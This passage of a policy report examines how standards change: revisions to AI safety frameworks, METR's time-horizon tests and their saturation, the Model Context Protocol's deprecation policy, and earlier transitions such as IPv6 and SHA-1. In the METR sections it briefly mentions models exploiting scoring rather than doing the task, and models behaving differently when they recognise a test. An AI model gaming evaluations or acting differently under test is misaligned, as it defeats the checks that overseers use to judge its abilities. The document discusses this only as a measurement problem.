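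Companies could meet much of this duty with a redline, a copy of the document that marks every addition and deletion. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0. For the next revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, Zhu found that the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries did not disclose two of them under the strict standard. A redline also does not rely on the company to decide what is material, a term that SB 53 does not define. However, an important change can be hard to spot among minor edits, so readers would also benefit from a list of the important changes.

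Readers can check either one only if the old text remains available and each version has its own label. Developers replaced nine files without giving them a new version label. In one of these replacements, Meta narrowed the scope of its whole framework by excluding models that only matched the most advanced ones. Anthropic's separate compliance framework includes a list of changes, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the list is complete.

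## AI capability tests: changing the measure without losing the record

Companies use capability tests to decide when a model needs the stronger safeguards in their safety frameworks. A test that has become too easy cannot support that decision, but replacing it can change the score of the same model. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has had both problems with its time horizon test. It published the test in March 2025 and had revised it twice by November 2026.

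### What a time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model by the length of the tasks it can do. If a model has a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time on tasks that would take a human expert two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the expert. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results.

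METR estimates the horizon in three steps.

1. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses estimates.
2. It gives the model suitable tools and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check for runs in which the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.
3. It fits a curve to the results that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

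The curve has this form, where *t* is the human working time, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

If *h* is 4 hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance of success on a one-hour task, 50 per cent on a four-hour task and 20 per cent on a 16-hour task.

These are averages over many tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

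The professionals also came to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for an experienced colleague. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In January 2026, METR reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. A threshold of "ten hours" therefore means little unless the rule also specifies the set of tasks.

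### Why a test stops telling models apart

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 20 hours, and two models follow the curve above with horizons of 40 and 80 hours. The weaker model would pass 67 per cent of the longest tasks and the stronger one 80 per cent. If the suite has ten such tasks, the difference is about one task, so a lucky run or a scoring error could hide that one model's horizon is twice the other's.

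In February 2026, METR could not measure the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test suite had only 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that many of the human times for long tasks were guesses. If a law had required extra safeguards at 24 hours, nobody could have said whether it applied to this model.

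METR noted in March that none of its tasks took longer than 30 hours, so the top of that interval, 66 hours, could come only from extending the curve beyond the data. Small choices in the analysis also matter more when horizons approach the length of the longest tasks. When METR fixed a statistical mistake that month, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent, while those of earlier models changed less. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

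### The first revision

METR's first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) released TH1.1, which had 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or estimated human time of 53 others. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing instructions, scoring errors or scoring that a model could easily exploit. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them.

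METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used program from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with Vivaria, and GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6 with Inspect. METR also ran three models on the new tasks, and their horizons were almost the same with either program. It concluded that the new tasks and random variation caused most of the changes in its estimates.

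| Model | Horizon on TH1, minutes | Horizon on TH1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Six of these seven new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals. This is only mildly reassuring, because the intervals allow for a completely different set of tasks, and most TH1.1 tasks came from TH1.

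Older models' estimated time horizons fell and newer models' rose, so progress looked faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time of the longest horizon fell from 165 days on TH1 to 131 on TH1.1. For those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that a better suite was worth slightly changing what was measured.

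METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 scores. Of the other 19, some were no longer publicly available, some needed major changes to the software that connects them to tools, and the rest had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. For the period before 2023, METR had to join the old estimates to the new ones. A laboratory can usually find an old car to retest, but a company that withdraws an AI model can make it unavailable to every outside tester at once.

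The doubling time is more dependable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Accounting for people who failed a task raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. An error that doubles every horizon leaves the growth rate unchanged but could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

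### How long a test suite lasts

METR's doubling times give a rough way to predict when a suite will saturate. Its headroom is the longest horizon it can measure reliably, divided by the horizon of the best current model. Then:

useful life = doubling time × log₂(headroom)

On TH1.1, the time horizons of leading models doubled about every 4.3 months for models since 2023 and every 2.9 months for models since 2024. These figures come from METR's mostly software tasks and may not hold for other abilities. If a suite can measure horizons eight times as long as the best model's, later models would reach its ceiling after three doublings, or about 11 months at the midpoint of 3.6 months per doubling. Raising the limit to 16 times would add only another 3.6 months.

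TH1.1 lasted less time than the formula predicts. At its release, the best model in METR's table had a horizon of 5.3 hours. The suite's reliable ceiling of 16 hours was about three times that, which gives a useful life of just under six months. But METR already called the suite nearly saturated in its progress report for February 2026. It added the warning about the 16-hour ceiling on 8 May, little more than three months after the release, when it published a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The formula assumes steady growth, but a single new model can jump several months ahead of the trend, so test developers need to start on a replacement well before the predicted date.

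### The November 2026 update

METR published the next version, TH2, on 20 November 2026, more than six months after that warning. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in the accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

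These tasks are closer to a researcher's work but harder to turn into a stable measure. A computer can check whether a program runs, but people have to judge whether a proposed experiment is worth doing. Judges may disagree, and the same judge may become stricter after seeing better work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Very long tasks also raise a problem with using human working time as the unit. Cotra points out that one person has to do a typical one-hour task, such as fixing a bug, from start to finish, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If AI agents can also divide up work, a model that handles 80-hour tasks reliably might make progress on much larger projects, and human working time would no longer be a good guide to difficulty. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead.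 Scores in that unit would not be comparable with METR's earlier results unless someone measured in both units.

### Converting a threshold to a new test

A linking study can show how to convert a threshold from an old test to a new one. In a hypothetical example, a company must add safeguards to any model that scores 10 hours or more on the old test.

| Model | Old test, hours | New test, hours | Ratio |
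|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| C | 8 | 12 | 1.5 |
| D | 16 | 40 | 2.5 |

Models A, B and C all score 1.5 times as high on the new test, so the 10-hour threshold becomes 15 hours. The same ratio would give Model D 24 hours on the new test, but it scores 40, possibly because the old test had too few hard tasks to measure D's full ability. With enough of them, D might have scored about 27 hours on the old test, which would match the ratio for the other three.

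The company could also use D in the conversion by drawing a straight line between the results for C and D. A score of 10 on the old test would then correspond to 19 on the new one. A new model that scored 17 would need safeguards under the first conversion but not the second. Results from more models with old scores between 8 and 16 would help settle which conversion to use, but if the old test is already unreliable in that range, the company should have converted the scores earlier.

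METR's results show that this difficulty also arises below the top of a test. Suppose a company had set a threshold of 100 minutes on TH1. Claude Opus 4, at 86 minutes, and o3, at 94, would both have been below it. On TH1.1 they scored 101 and 121, so both would cross the same threshold although neither model had changed. If the company scaled the threshold by the ratio of Opus 4's new score to its old one, it would rise to about 117 minutes and o3 would still cross it. If it used o3's ratio instead, the threshold would rise to about 129 minutes and neither model would cross it. METR says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10 or 20 per cent ahead of the previous best, but a difference of that size can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold and triggers a duty.

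A company that converts its own threshold has a reason to choose the more lenient method, much as carmakers gained from high test results when the EU converted their emission targets. A linking study is therefore more credible if an independent tester chooses the models and the method before anyone sees the scores.

Even an accurate conversion may change what the threshold means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of 228 tasks and 26 AI models, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A rule requiring a new safety review at every doubling would lead to several reviews in quick succession over the first range, with little real change in ability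 between them.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability has evenly spaced units, as a thermometer does. This limits claims about how much better one model is than another. A threshold can still be useful if testers have separately checked that models above it can do something dangerous. If they switch to a new test, they would need to repeat that check as well as convert the threshold.

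### Leaked questions and secret tests

A test can also lose its value when its questions or answers get into models' training data, which researchers call contamination. SWE-bench Verified was a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. OpenAI released it in 2024 after paying software developers to screen out faulty problems. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended that other developers do the same. It had found that many of the problems its models still failed had tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models could reproduce some published solutions from memory.

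Faulty scoring made models look worse than they were, while contamination made them look better. Near the top of the scale, an improvement of a few percentage points could therefore come from better programming or from more memorised answers. Faulty tasks are a particular problem for measuring very high reliability. If 2 per cent of tasks are impossible to pass, no model can reach a 99 per cent success rate.

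Keeping the questions secret reduces contamination. METR has private tasks and does not let the companies that run open models for it retain any data. But *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, argues that developers can still work out what to train on from published descriptions of the tasks. Since the suite has few long tasks, a model that gets several more of them right, through luck or narrow training, can gain a much longer time horizon. Secrecy also does not prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested, and models that recognise this may behave differently.

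Outsiders cannot look for mistakes in tasks they have never seen. METR found enough faults in its own suite to change or remove dozens of tasks, and a less careful tester might have left them in. METR publishes its raw results and analysis code, so ErnestScribbler could recheck the calculations without access to every task. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which might distort the doubling time, and had to ask METR for the data. Testers could also publish retired tasks, which would let outsiders check past results without giving developers help with the current test.

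### Comparing over time or measuring what matters now

The main argument for keeping an old test is that a new one interrupts the record of results. If METR had changed its tasks with every release, nobody could separate progress in AI from changes in the test. But an unchanged suite would soon have given all the leading models roughly equal scores, and it would have kept the tasks that METR knew to be faulty. METR kept the TH1 results available beside those from TH1.1, labelled each series, and listed its corrections by date. Readers can therefore see that the 55 per cent rise in GPT-5's horizon came from the new test and not from an improvement in the model.

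A consistent record is also of limited use if the test does not represent the work people care about. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's measure with the length of tasks that models could complete inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap may come from the projections, which Naam took from scores on a different capability index. METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

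This is a serious weakness for predicting how many jobs AI could do, but it may matter less for some dangerous abilities. An attacker who uses a model to break into a computer can see at once whether it worked, so that task is more like METR's cybersecurity tests than like office work. A test that overstates a model's usefulness to a company could still be a reasonable guide to its hacking ability, but testers would need separate evidence for each danger.

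In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance on automated tests of language models, covering how to set an evaluation's purpose, choose and run suitable tests, and analyse and report the results. Setting the purpose first is useful because tracking progress and enforcing a threshold require different tests. To track progress, testers need tasks that stay the same and old models they can still run. To enforce a threshold, they need many tasks close to the threshold in difficulty, and may have to replace those tasks as soon as developers learn to train for them. One suite is unlikely to do both well for long, so an organisation that needs both could track progress with a small fixed set of tasks and enforce the threshold with a larger set that it renews.

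## Agent protocols: how the Model Context Protocol changes its own rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used convention for connecting AI agents to outside tools. In July 2026 its maintainers adopted a rule that a feature must normally stay in the protocol for at least twelve months after they mark it for removal. The protocol version that introduced this rule also removed the opening exchange used by every earlier connection, with no waiting period. Four months later, nearly three-quarters of the public servers that researchers could classify still supported only the old way of connecting.

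### What happens when an agent calls a tool

Without a shared protocol, developers may have to write a separate connection for each pair of agent and tool, so 10 agents and 20 tools could need 200 connections. With MCP, each of the 30 agents and tools only has to support the protocol once.

The client is the part of an AI application that handles these connections. A server is a small program that offers tools, such as one for searching a company's files. A tool call takes four steps.

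1. The client asks the server for a list of its tools, with a description of each.
2. The model reads the descriptions, chooses a tool and fills in the details, such as a search term.
3. The client sends the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.
4. The client passes the result to the model, which decides what to do next.

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. In December 2025 it gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation subsidiary that it had founded with OpenAI, Google and other companies. Outsiders can propose changes, but a group of core maintainers makes the decisions and the lead maintainers can veto them. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) warns that this leaves a few people and companies in control of what may become critical infrastructure. The paper contrasts this arrangement with the IETF, whose leaders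 are formally accountable to its community, though people dispute how open the IETF is in practice.

The protocol has spread quickly. Bucknall and colleagues cite more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, about 15 months after its release. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. The project's release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code developers use to build clients and servers. That figure overstates the number of users, since one company's automated systems may download the same kit many times.

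### Five versions in under two years

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) name each version by date and use a new date only for incompatible changes, according to the protocol's versioning page. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 servers chosen at random from the official registry and found all five versions still in use.

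| Version | Notable change | Sampled servers that answered with it, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | First release | 17 |
| March 2025 | Added batching | 103 |
| June 2025 | Removed batching | 65 |
| November 2025 | Set up a formal governance structure | 338 |
| July 2026 | Removed the handshake and sessions | 149 |

Of the 149 servers on the newest version, 123 also answered with an older one and so appear twice.

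Batching let a client send several requests in one message. The maintainers added it on 26 March 2025 and removed it twelve weeks later, in the next version, without a deprecation period. Developers who had promptly added support then had to remove it. By contrast, the maintainers had called an early method of connecting over the web "deprecated" since March 2025 without saying when they would remove it. They also described some settings as "soft-deprecated", a term they had never defined.

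### Why the maintainers removed the handshake

Before July 2026, a client opened each connection with a handshake, in which the client and server agreed on a protocol version and listed their optional capabilities. A web server could then issue a session ID for the client to repeat with every request. This caused trouble for companies that ran a server on many machines, because only one machine stored the session. They had to keep sending each client back to that machine or share session records across all the machines. If the machine failed, the client had to start again.

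Sessions were also unreliable for storing information. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal to abolish them, explains that the protocol never defined how long a session lasted (Alexander, 2026). ChatGPT started a new one for every tool call, while many desktop programs kept one open until the user quit. A shop that tied a customer's basket to the session might therefore lose the basket's contents between calls, or mix purchases from separate conversations.

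In the new design, the shop's server creates a basket and returns a label for it, and the model includes that label in later calls. Several agents working on one order can also share a basket while each keeps its own browser window, which was not possible with sessions.

Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. If the server does not support that version, it returns an error listing the versions it does support, and the client retries with one they share. A client can also request the list beforehand. Servers therefore have to read the version field on every request, which may help MCP avoid the problem TLS had with servers that failed on version numbers they did not recognize. Whether MCP servers handle an unfamiliar version correctly will only become clear when the next incompatible one is released.

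### No deprecation period for the handshake

The official list of changes, Model Context Protocol (2026), lists the handshake and sessions as removed and lists deprecated features separately. Alexander's proposal describes the end of sessions as "a clean break", with "no deprecation window". The twelve-month rule would have required the maintainers to deprecate the handshake and sessions in July 2026 and keep them until at least July 2027.

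Developers did have some warning, since the maintainers published their plan in December 2025 and fixed the text of the new version on 21 May 2026, ten weeks before its release. When they announced that text, the maintainers said that the change was fundamental enough to need a clean break and that they did not intend such breaks to be the norm.

The Model Context Protocol proposal to remove the handshake rejected making it optional because every client and server would have needed two sets of code. Alexander adds that a client could not safely save a server's list of tools for later while any server might still change its list between sessions.

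These are reasonable arguments for a simpler specification, but developers who want to reach both old and new software still have to support both methods. The official kits handle much of this work, since one server built with the new TypeScript kit can answer either kind of client.

Removing sessions probably disrupted few servers. Alexander used an AI model to classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source servers. In 90 per cent, the code made no reference to session numbers, and another 6 per cent needed only routine deletions. The remaining 4 per cent or so relied on sessions to store data, direct traffic or check logins. The sample excluded private code, where companies may have built more of the complicated systems that direct traffic by session.

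### How old and new software connect

Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) sets out which combinations work.

| | Old server | Server supporting both | New-only server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old client | Works | Works | Fails |
| Client supporting both | Works | Works | Works |
| New-only client | Fails | Works | Works |

Over the web, a client that supports both methods tries a new-style request first and falls back to the handshake if the reply shows that the server did not recognize the request. A client that supports only the handshake cannot switch to the new method. Under the specification, new-only servers should therefore list their supported versions in the error message, which may be the only explanation the user gets.

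A client that supports only the new rules can also fail in a less obvious way. Priyadarshini (2026) points out in *MCP is going stateless, and the upgrade breaks in both directions* that an old server may carry out the client's request under the old rules, so the call appears to have worked.

The main problem has been servers that drop the old method too early. *Migrate to the MCP 2026-07-28 Spec* (Tiwari, 2026), a guide by a developer of MCP testing tools, reports that people who had upgraded their servers were asking why some clients could no longer connect. Tiwari advises them to count old-style requests and drop support for the old method only after the number has stayed near zero for several weeks. That could take a long time, because the official TypeScript client still opens with the old handshake by default (Model Context Protocol, *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*).

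### How the deprecation policy works

Under the Model Context Protocol's new policy, every feature is Active, Deprecated or Removed. Retiring one involves the following steps.

1. **Grounds.** Someone proposes deprecation because another feature does the same job, because the feature poses a security, privacy or compatibility risk that nobody can fix in place, or because too few people use it to justify maintaining it.
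2. **Migration path.** The proposal explains what developers should do instead, or states that they need do nothing. Any replacement must already be part of the protocol or arrive in the same version.
3. **Waiting period.** The feature stays for at least twelve months, counted from the release of the version that first marks it as deprecated.
4. **Public register.** The maintainers list the feature on one page with its replacement and earliest removal date.
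5. **Warnings in software.** The main official kits must mark the feature as deprecated in their next release and should warn developers whose programs use it. A kit that persistently fails to mark such features can lose its official rank.
6. **Removal.** After the waiting period, the core maintainers may remove the feature once they have checked that its replacement is still active. They can also leave it in place for longer.

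The maintainers can shorten the wait to 90 days if a feature poses an active security risk. There must be a published security advisory or documented attacks, and no fix can be available that would leave the feature in place.

The twelve-month minimum is a compromise. Large companies had described indefinite support for old versions as "corrosive tech debt", and the maintainers were reluctant to promise more than a year in a fast-moving field. If the maintainers publish a version every six months, kit developers have one cycle to add the replacement and everyone else has a second cycle to adopt it.

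The July version deprecated several features, including one called sampling, which lets a server use the client's AI model. Sampling can be removed no earlier than the first version released on or after 28 July 2027. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* explains that the official Python kit still supports all the deprecated features and attaches a warning to each.

By that summer the maintainers had not removed anything under the policy, and they had published conflicting dates for when they could remove the early web connection method. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the public register, allowed removal three months after they approved the policy, but they promised a "year-long offramp" in the release announcement.

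The policy's authors acknowledge several gaps:

- The project collects no shared usage data, so a claim that hardly anyone uses a feature depends on the word of the people who maintain the kits.
- The protocol's messages contain no deprecation warning. A developer who neither uses an official kit nor reads the list of changes may learn of a removal only when something breaks.
- There is no experimental tier with a shorter waiting period. Under the new rule, the maintainers would have had to keep batching for another year after deciding it was a mistake.
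- The policy does not say how long a kit must support each version. If a kit supported only the latest one, a developer who updated it in June 2026 and next in September 2027 could miss the whole warning period.

The missing experimental tier is partly made up for by extensions, which are optional additions that developers can revise separately from the main protocol. The maintainers moved a feature for long-running tasks from the protocol into an extension after early users found it needed redesigning.

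### How many servers have moved

Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* says that developers adopted the July version "almost immediately". Its examples are mostly large providers, such as GitHub, Cloudflare and Amazon. Wang and colleagues got different results from a random sample of 1,000 servers. They sent each server one old-style and one new-style request in October, and repeated the test a month later.

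| What the server supported | 24 October | 24 November |
|---|---|---|
| Old method only | 499 | 400 |
| Both methods | 98 | 123 |
| New method only | 29 | 26 |
| Unknown because it required a login | 292 | 275 |
| Unknown for other reasons | 82 | 176 |

Among servers whose method was visible, the share limited to the old method fell from 79.7 to 72.9 per cent, partly because old servers went offline, including 46 at one hosting provider.

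Of the 422 old-only servers that the researchers could classify in both months, 27 (6.4 per cent) had added the new method and none had dropped the old one. Sixteen of the 27 belonged to one domain. Seventeen had required a login for the new-style request in October, so they may have supported it already. Excluding all servers that had required a login for that request leaves 386, of which 10 (2.6 per cent) had added the new method. At those monthly rates, half of the old-only servers would add the new method within ten months to just over two years, though two measurements are too few for a reliable forecast.

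The two accounts are compatible because the sample counts a hobbyist's server the same as GitHub's, so the new method's share of tool calls could be much higher than its share of servers. But a client still needs the handshake to reach most public servers, and the maintainers have set no date for retiring the versions that use it.

### Agent2Agent and NIST

Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. A2A lets agents find each other and share work. A travel-booking agent could use MCP to check a customer's calendar and A2A to request a flight change from an airline's agent. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) therefore treats the two as layers of one system rather than rivals.

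*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that A2A reached version 1.0 in April 2026 and has the support of more than 150 organisations. By software convention, version 1.0 means that a design has settled. MCP names its versions by date, so a company that built on the November 2025 version could not tell from the name that the next one would be incompatible.

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Bucknall and colleagues report that by October it had supported a concept paper on identifying agents and controlling what they may do, and a request for comments on agent security. By then tens of thousands of MCP servers were running, so any standard NIST recommends will probably have to work with protocols companies have chosen for themselves.

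### Standardising early or waiting

The history of the internet shows the risk of waiting to test a standard until it is complete. In the 1980s, international standards bodies tried to write a complete set of network protocols, called OSI, before anyone had working versions. European governments and large companies such as IBM backed OSI, but the simpler TCP/IP protocols, which engineers tested as they wrote them, spread in the meantime. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were organising their work by email over TCP/IP.

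MCP's early release brought it similar reach and evidence a committee would have struggled to get in advance. Nobody could have known that ChatGPT and desktop programs would interpret sessions so differently until both supported them. But some of the trouble was foreseeable, since web engineers have long preferred requests that any server can answer. One developer quoted by InfoQ (2026) wrote, "In retrospect, stateful MCP was clearly wrong." A longer review by people who run large web services might have caught the problem before the first release.

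Releasing early seems to have been the better choice for MCP. The maintainers corrected a basic mistake within two years, while few servers depended on sessions. The same correction would get harder each year as developers added servers, so the argument for early release is much weaker if a protocol has no reliable way to change versions.

### Should security rules follow the same timetable?

Early internet protocols had no way to check that a message came from its stated address. Their designers trusted a small academic community, and adding security later proved slow and expensive, partly because early adopters gained little until others joined them. Bucknall and colleagues argue that agent protocols could develop the same problem.

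The July version of MCP tightened several login rules. One is meant to stop an attacker from confusing a client about which login service it is dealing with. Clients must now check the login service's name if its reply includes one, but login services are only advised to include it. The maintainers expect a later version to make clients reject replies without a name. Until then, a user may lack this protection because the login service has not upgraded.

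The policy lets the maintainers remove a dangerous feature faster than an inconvenient one, but a new security rule spreads only as fast as people adopt the version that contains it. Wang and colleagues could not measure that speed for servers that required a login, where login rules matter most, because those servers usually did not reveal which version they supported.

Companies with popular clients could set a separate timetable for security. Claude's directory lists more than 950 MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Anthropic could require particular login checks for a listing, whichever version a server used, much as browser makers refused SHA-1 certificates. Moving faster has a drawback, since 90 days may be too short for a hospital or factory that has to test every update. The policy requires an advisory or documented attacks, which at least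 makes it harder to rush through an ordinary change by calling it urgent.

A protective feature should also be harder to remove than one that only adds convenience. The policy allows deprecation when few people use a feature, but people may avoid a security check because it is inconvenient, and those who do use it may depend on it.

Some security problems do not depend on the protocol's version. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public registry in August 2026. Among those with more than one version of their own, 40.6 per cent had silently changed what they offered. The paper also found that 4.2 per cent had moved to a different host while keeping the same registry name, and MCP does not notify existing clients when this happens. A user could therefore approve a server run by one company and later send data to a machine run by another. Clients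 could reduce this risk now by asking for approval again whenever a server's address or list of tools changes.

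## What separated finished transitions from stalled ones

In every finished transition, somebody had the power to end use of the old standard. Australia converted to metric units, American television went digital, and browser makers removed SHA-1 from the public web. The United States never completed its metric conversion, and the internet still depends on IPv4. Deadlines, compatibility and payments for old equipment each helped in some cases and failed in others.

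The table compares nine transitions. It omits the EU's AI standards and California's compute threshold because nobody has replaced either of them yet.

| Transition | Could old and new work together? | Did the first to move gain? | Who could set and enforce a date? | Who paid the legacy cost? | Did a workaround keep the old standard alive? | How far did it get? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 to IPv6 | Only through translation | Usually not | Nobody | Each network | Yes, address sharing | About half of Google's users |
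| Metric units, Australia | Yes, by converting figures | Exporters did, shops did not | Federal and state governments | Mostly businesses and households | Little, because the Board restricted dual labels | Over 90% by 1981 |
| Metric units, United States | Yes, by converting figures | Some large companies did | Congress, which set no general date | Each business that converted | Yes, using both systems | Partial |
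| Digital television, United States | Yes, with a converter box | Viewers gained little | Congress and the FCC | Viewers, with federal coupons | No | Complete for full-power stations in 2009 |
| SHA-1 to SHA-256 | Yes, except on some old devices | No, certificate authorities risked losing customers | Browser makers | Website owners and users of old devices | Briefly, for some payment terminals | Complete on the public web in 2017 |
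| TLS 1.2 to TLS 1.3 | Yes, after engineers disguised the new version | Yes, when both ends supported it | Browser makers, for their own users | Software developers | Yes, servers can still accept TLS 1.2 | In use alongside TLS 1.2 |
| NEDC to WLTP car tests | Only by converting results | Yes, high results eased later targets | The EU | Carmakers | Until 2020, for judging targets | Complete for new cars |
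| METR's first test suite to its second | Only by retesting models | Yes, METR got a better test | METR | METR | No | Complete, and METR has since released a third |
| MCP with a handshake to MCP without one | Only if one side supported both | Companies running servers on many machines did | Nobody, for other people's servers | Client and server developers | Yes, software that supports both | 73% of classifiable servers still old-only |

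This report counts a transition as finished if the old standard has gone out of normal use. Five of the nine transitions are finished, and in all five someone could enforce a deadline. No other column in the table separates finished transitions from the rest as well. This is partly due to the definition, since an authority that can withdraw the old standard is well placed to end its normal use. But the authority also has to use that power, which did not happen in American metric conversion.

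### Why people adopt a new protocol

Thaler and Aboba (2008) drew lessons from eight case studies for the Internet Architecture Board in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218). They concluded that, at the start, it matters most that a protocol meets a real need and benefits early adopters even if the rest of the internet does not support it.

Technical quality made little difference to initial success. WEP, an early security method for Wi-Fi, spread despite serious flaws because network owners had no alternative and could each turn it on without waiting for others. Multicast, which delivers one stream to many receivers, could save a lot of bandwidth, but every router between sender and receiver had to support it, and it did not catch on across the wider internet.

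Address sharing met both conditions from the start and IPv6 met neither, which helps explain why address sharing spread so much faster.

The two conditions explain the end of SHA-1 less well, because certificate authorities had no reason to move first and browser makers had to force the change. Television viewers also had little reason of their own to switch. Thaler and Aboba's factors are therefore more useful for predicting whether people will adopt a standard voluntarily than whether they will all abandon the old one.

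Security flaws did not seem to limit a protocol's early success either, partly because attackers often ignore a protocol until many people use it. MCP's rapid growth is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

### What a transition plan should contain

A later document from the same board, RFC 8170, deals with planning. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, recommended that a plan include at least six things:

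1. An account of what people already use, including products that depart from the standard. Engineers lacked this for TLS 1.3 and discovered the scale of the middlebox problem only when connections failed.
2. The incentives of everyone involved, including the costs of retraining staff and changing billing systems. Thaler warns that wishful thinking can distort this analysis.
3. The phases of the transition and the condition for starting each one, which can be a date or a level of use.
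4. A way to measure success.
5. A contingency plan. On World IPv6 Day, companies planned to switch IPv6 off again after 24 hours, but some found no problems and left it on.
6. A way to inform the people affected and respond to what they report.

The American television switch eventually had most of these, including regular surveys of homes that were not ready and the Wilmington trial. IPv6 had a transition plan within a year of its first specification, but internet providers and websites had little reason to carry it out. Some early advocates also exaggerated the benefits of IPv6, which led some people to doubt the protocol.

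American metric conversion shows that a sensible plan can still fail. The US metric study, published by what is now NIST, recommended a national programme much like Australia's, in which each sector would draw up its own timetable, but Congress dropped the study's ten-year target.

Thaler's list omits the power to enforce a date, probably because internet standards bodies rarely have it. Thaler calls timelines "impossible to impose on uncoordinated transitions at the scale of the Internet". Browser makers did impose a timeline for retiring SHA-1, but only a handful of companies had to coordinate.

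An IETF reviewer objected that the draft seemed to conflate adoption with transition. The table supports the distinction, because many networks have adopted IPv6 but almost none have been able to give up IPv4. The published version includes this distinction in its discussion of networks that run both protocols.

### Do mandates work?

The American switch to digital television is the best evidence that a shutdown can get the last holdouts to switch. In June 2008, 9.6 per cent of American homes with televisions were completely unready, according to Nielsen figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Transition to Digital Television*. The share fell to 2.5 per cent in the week before the final shutdown. By October 2009 it was 0.5 per cent, according to *Outside the Box* (2010), a report by NTIA, the agency that ran the coupon programme. About two million homes therefore became ready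 only around or after the day the signals ended, and more publicity could not have had the same effect as losing the picture.

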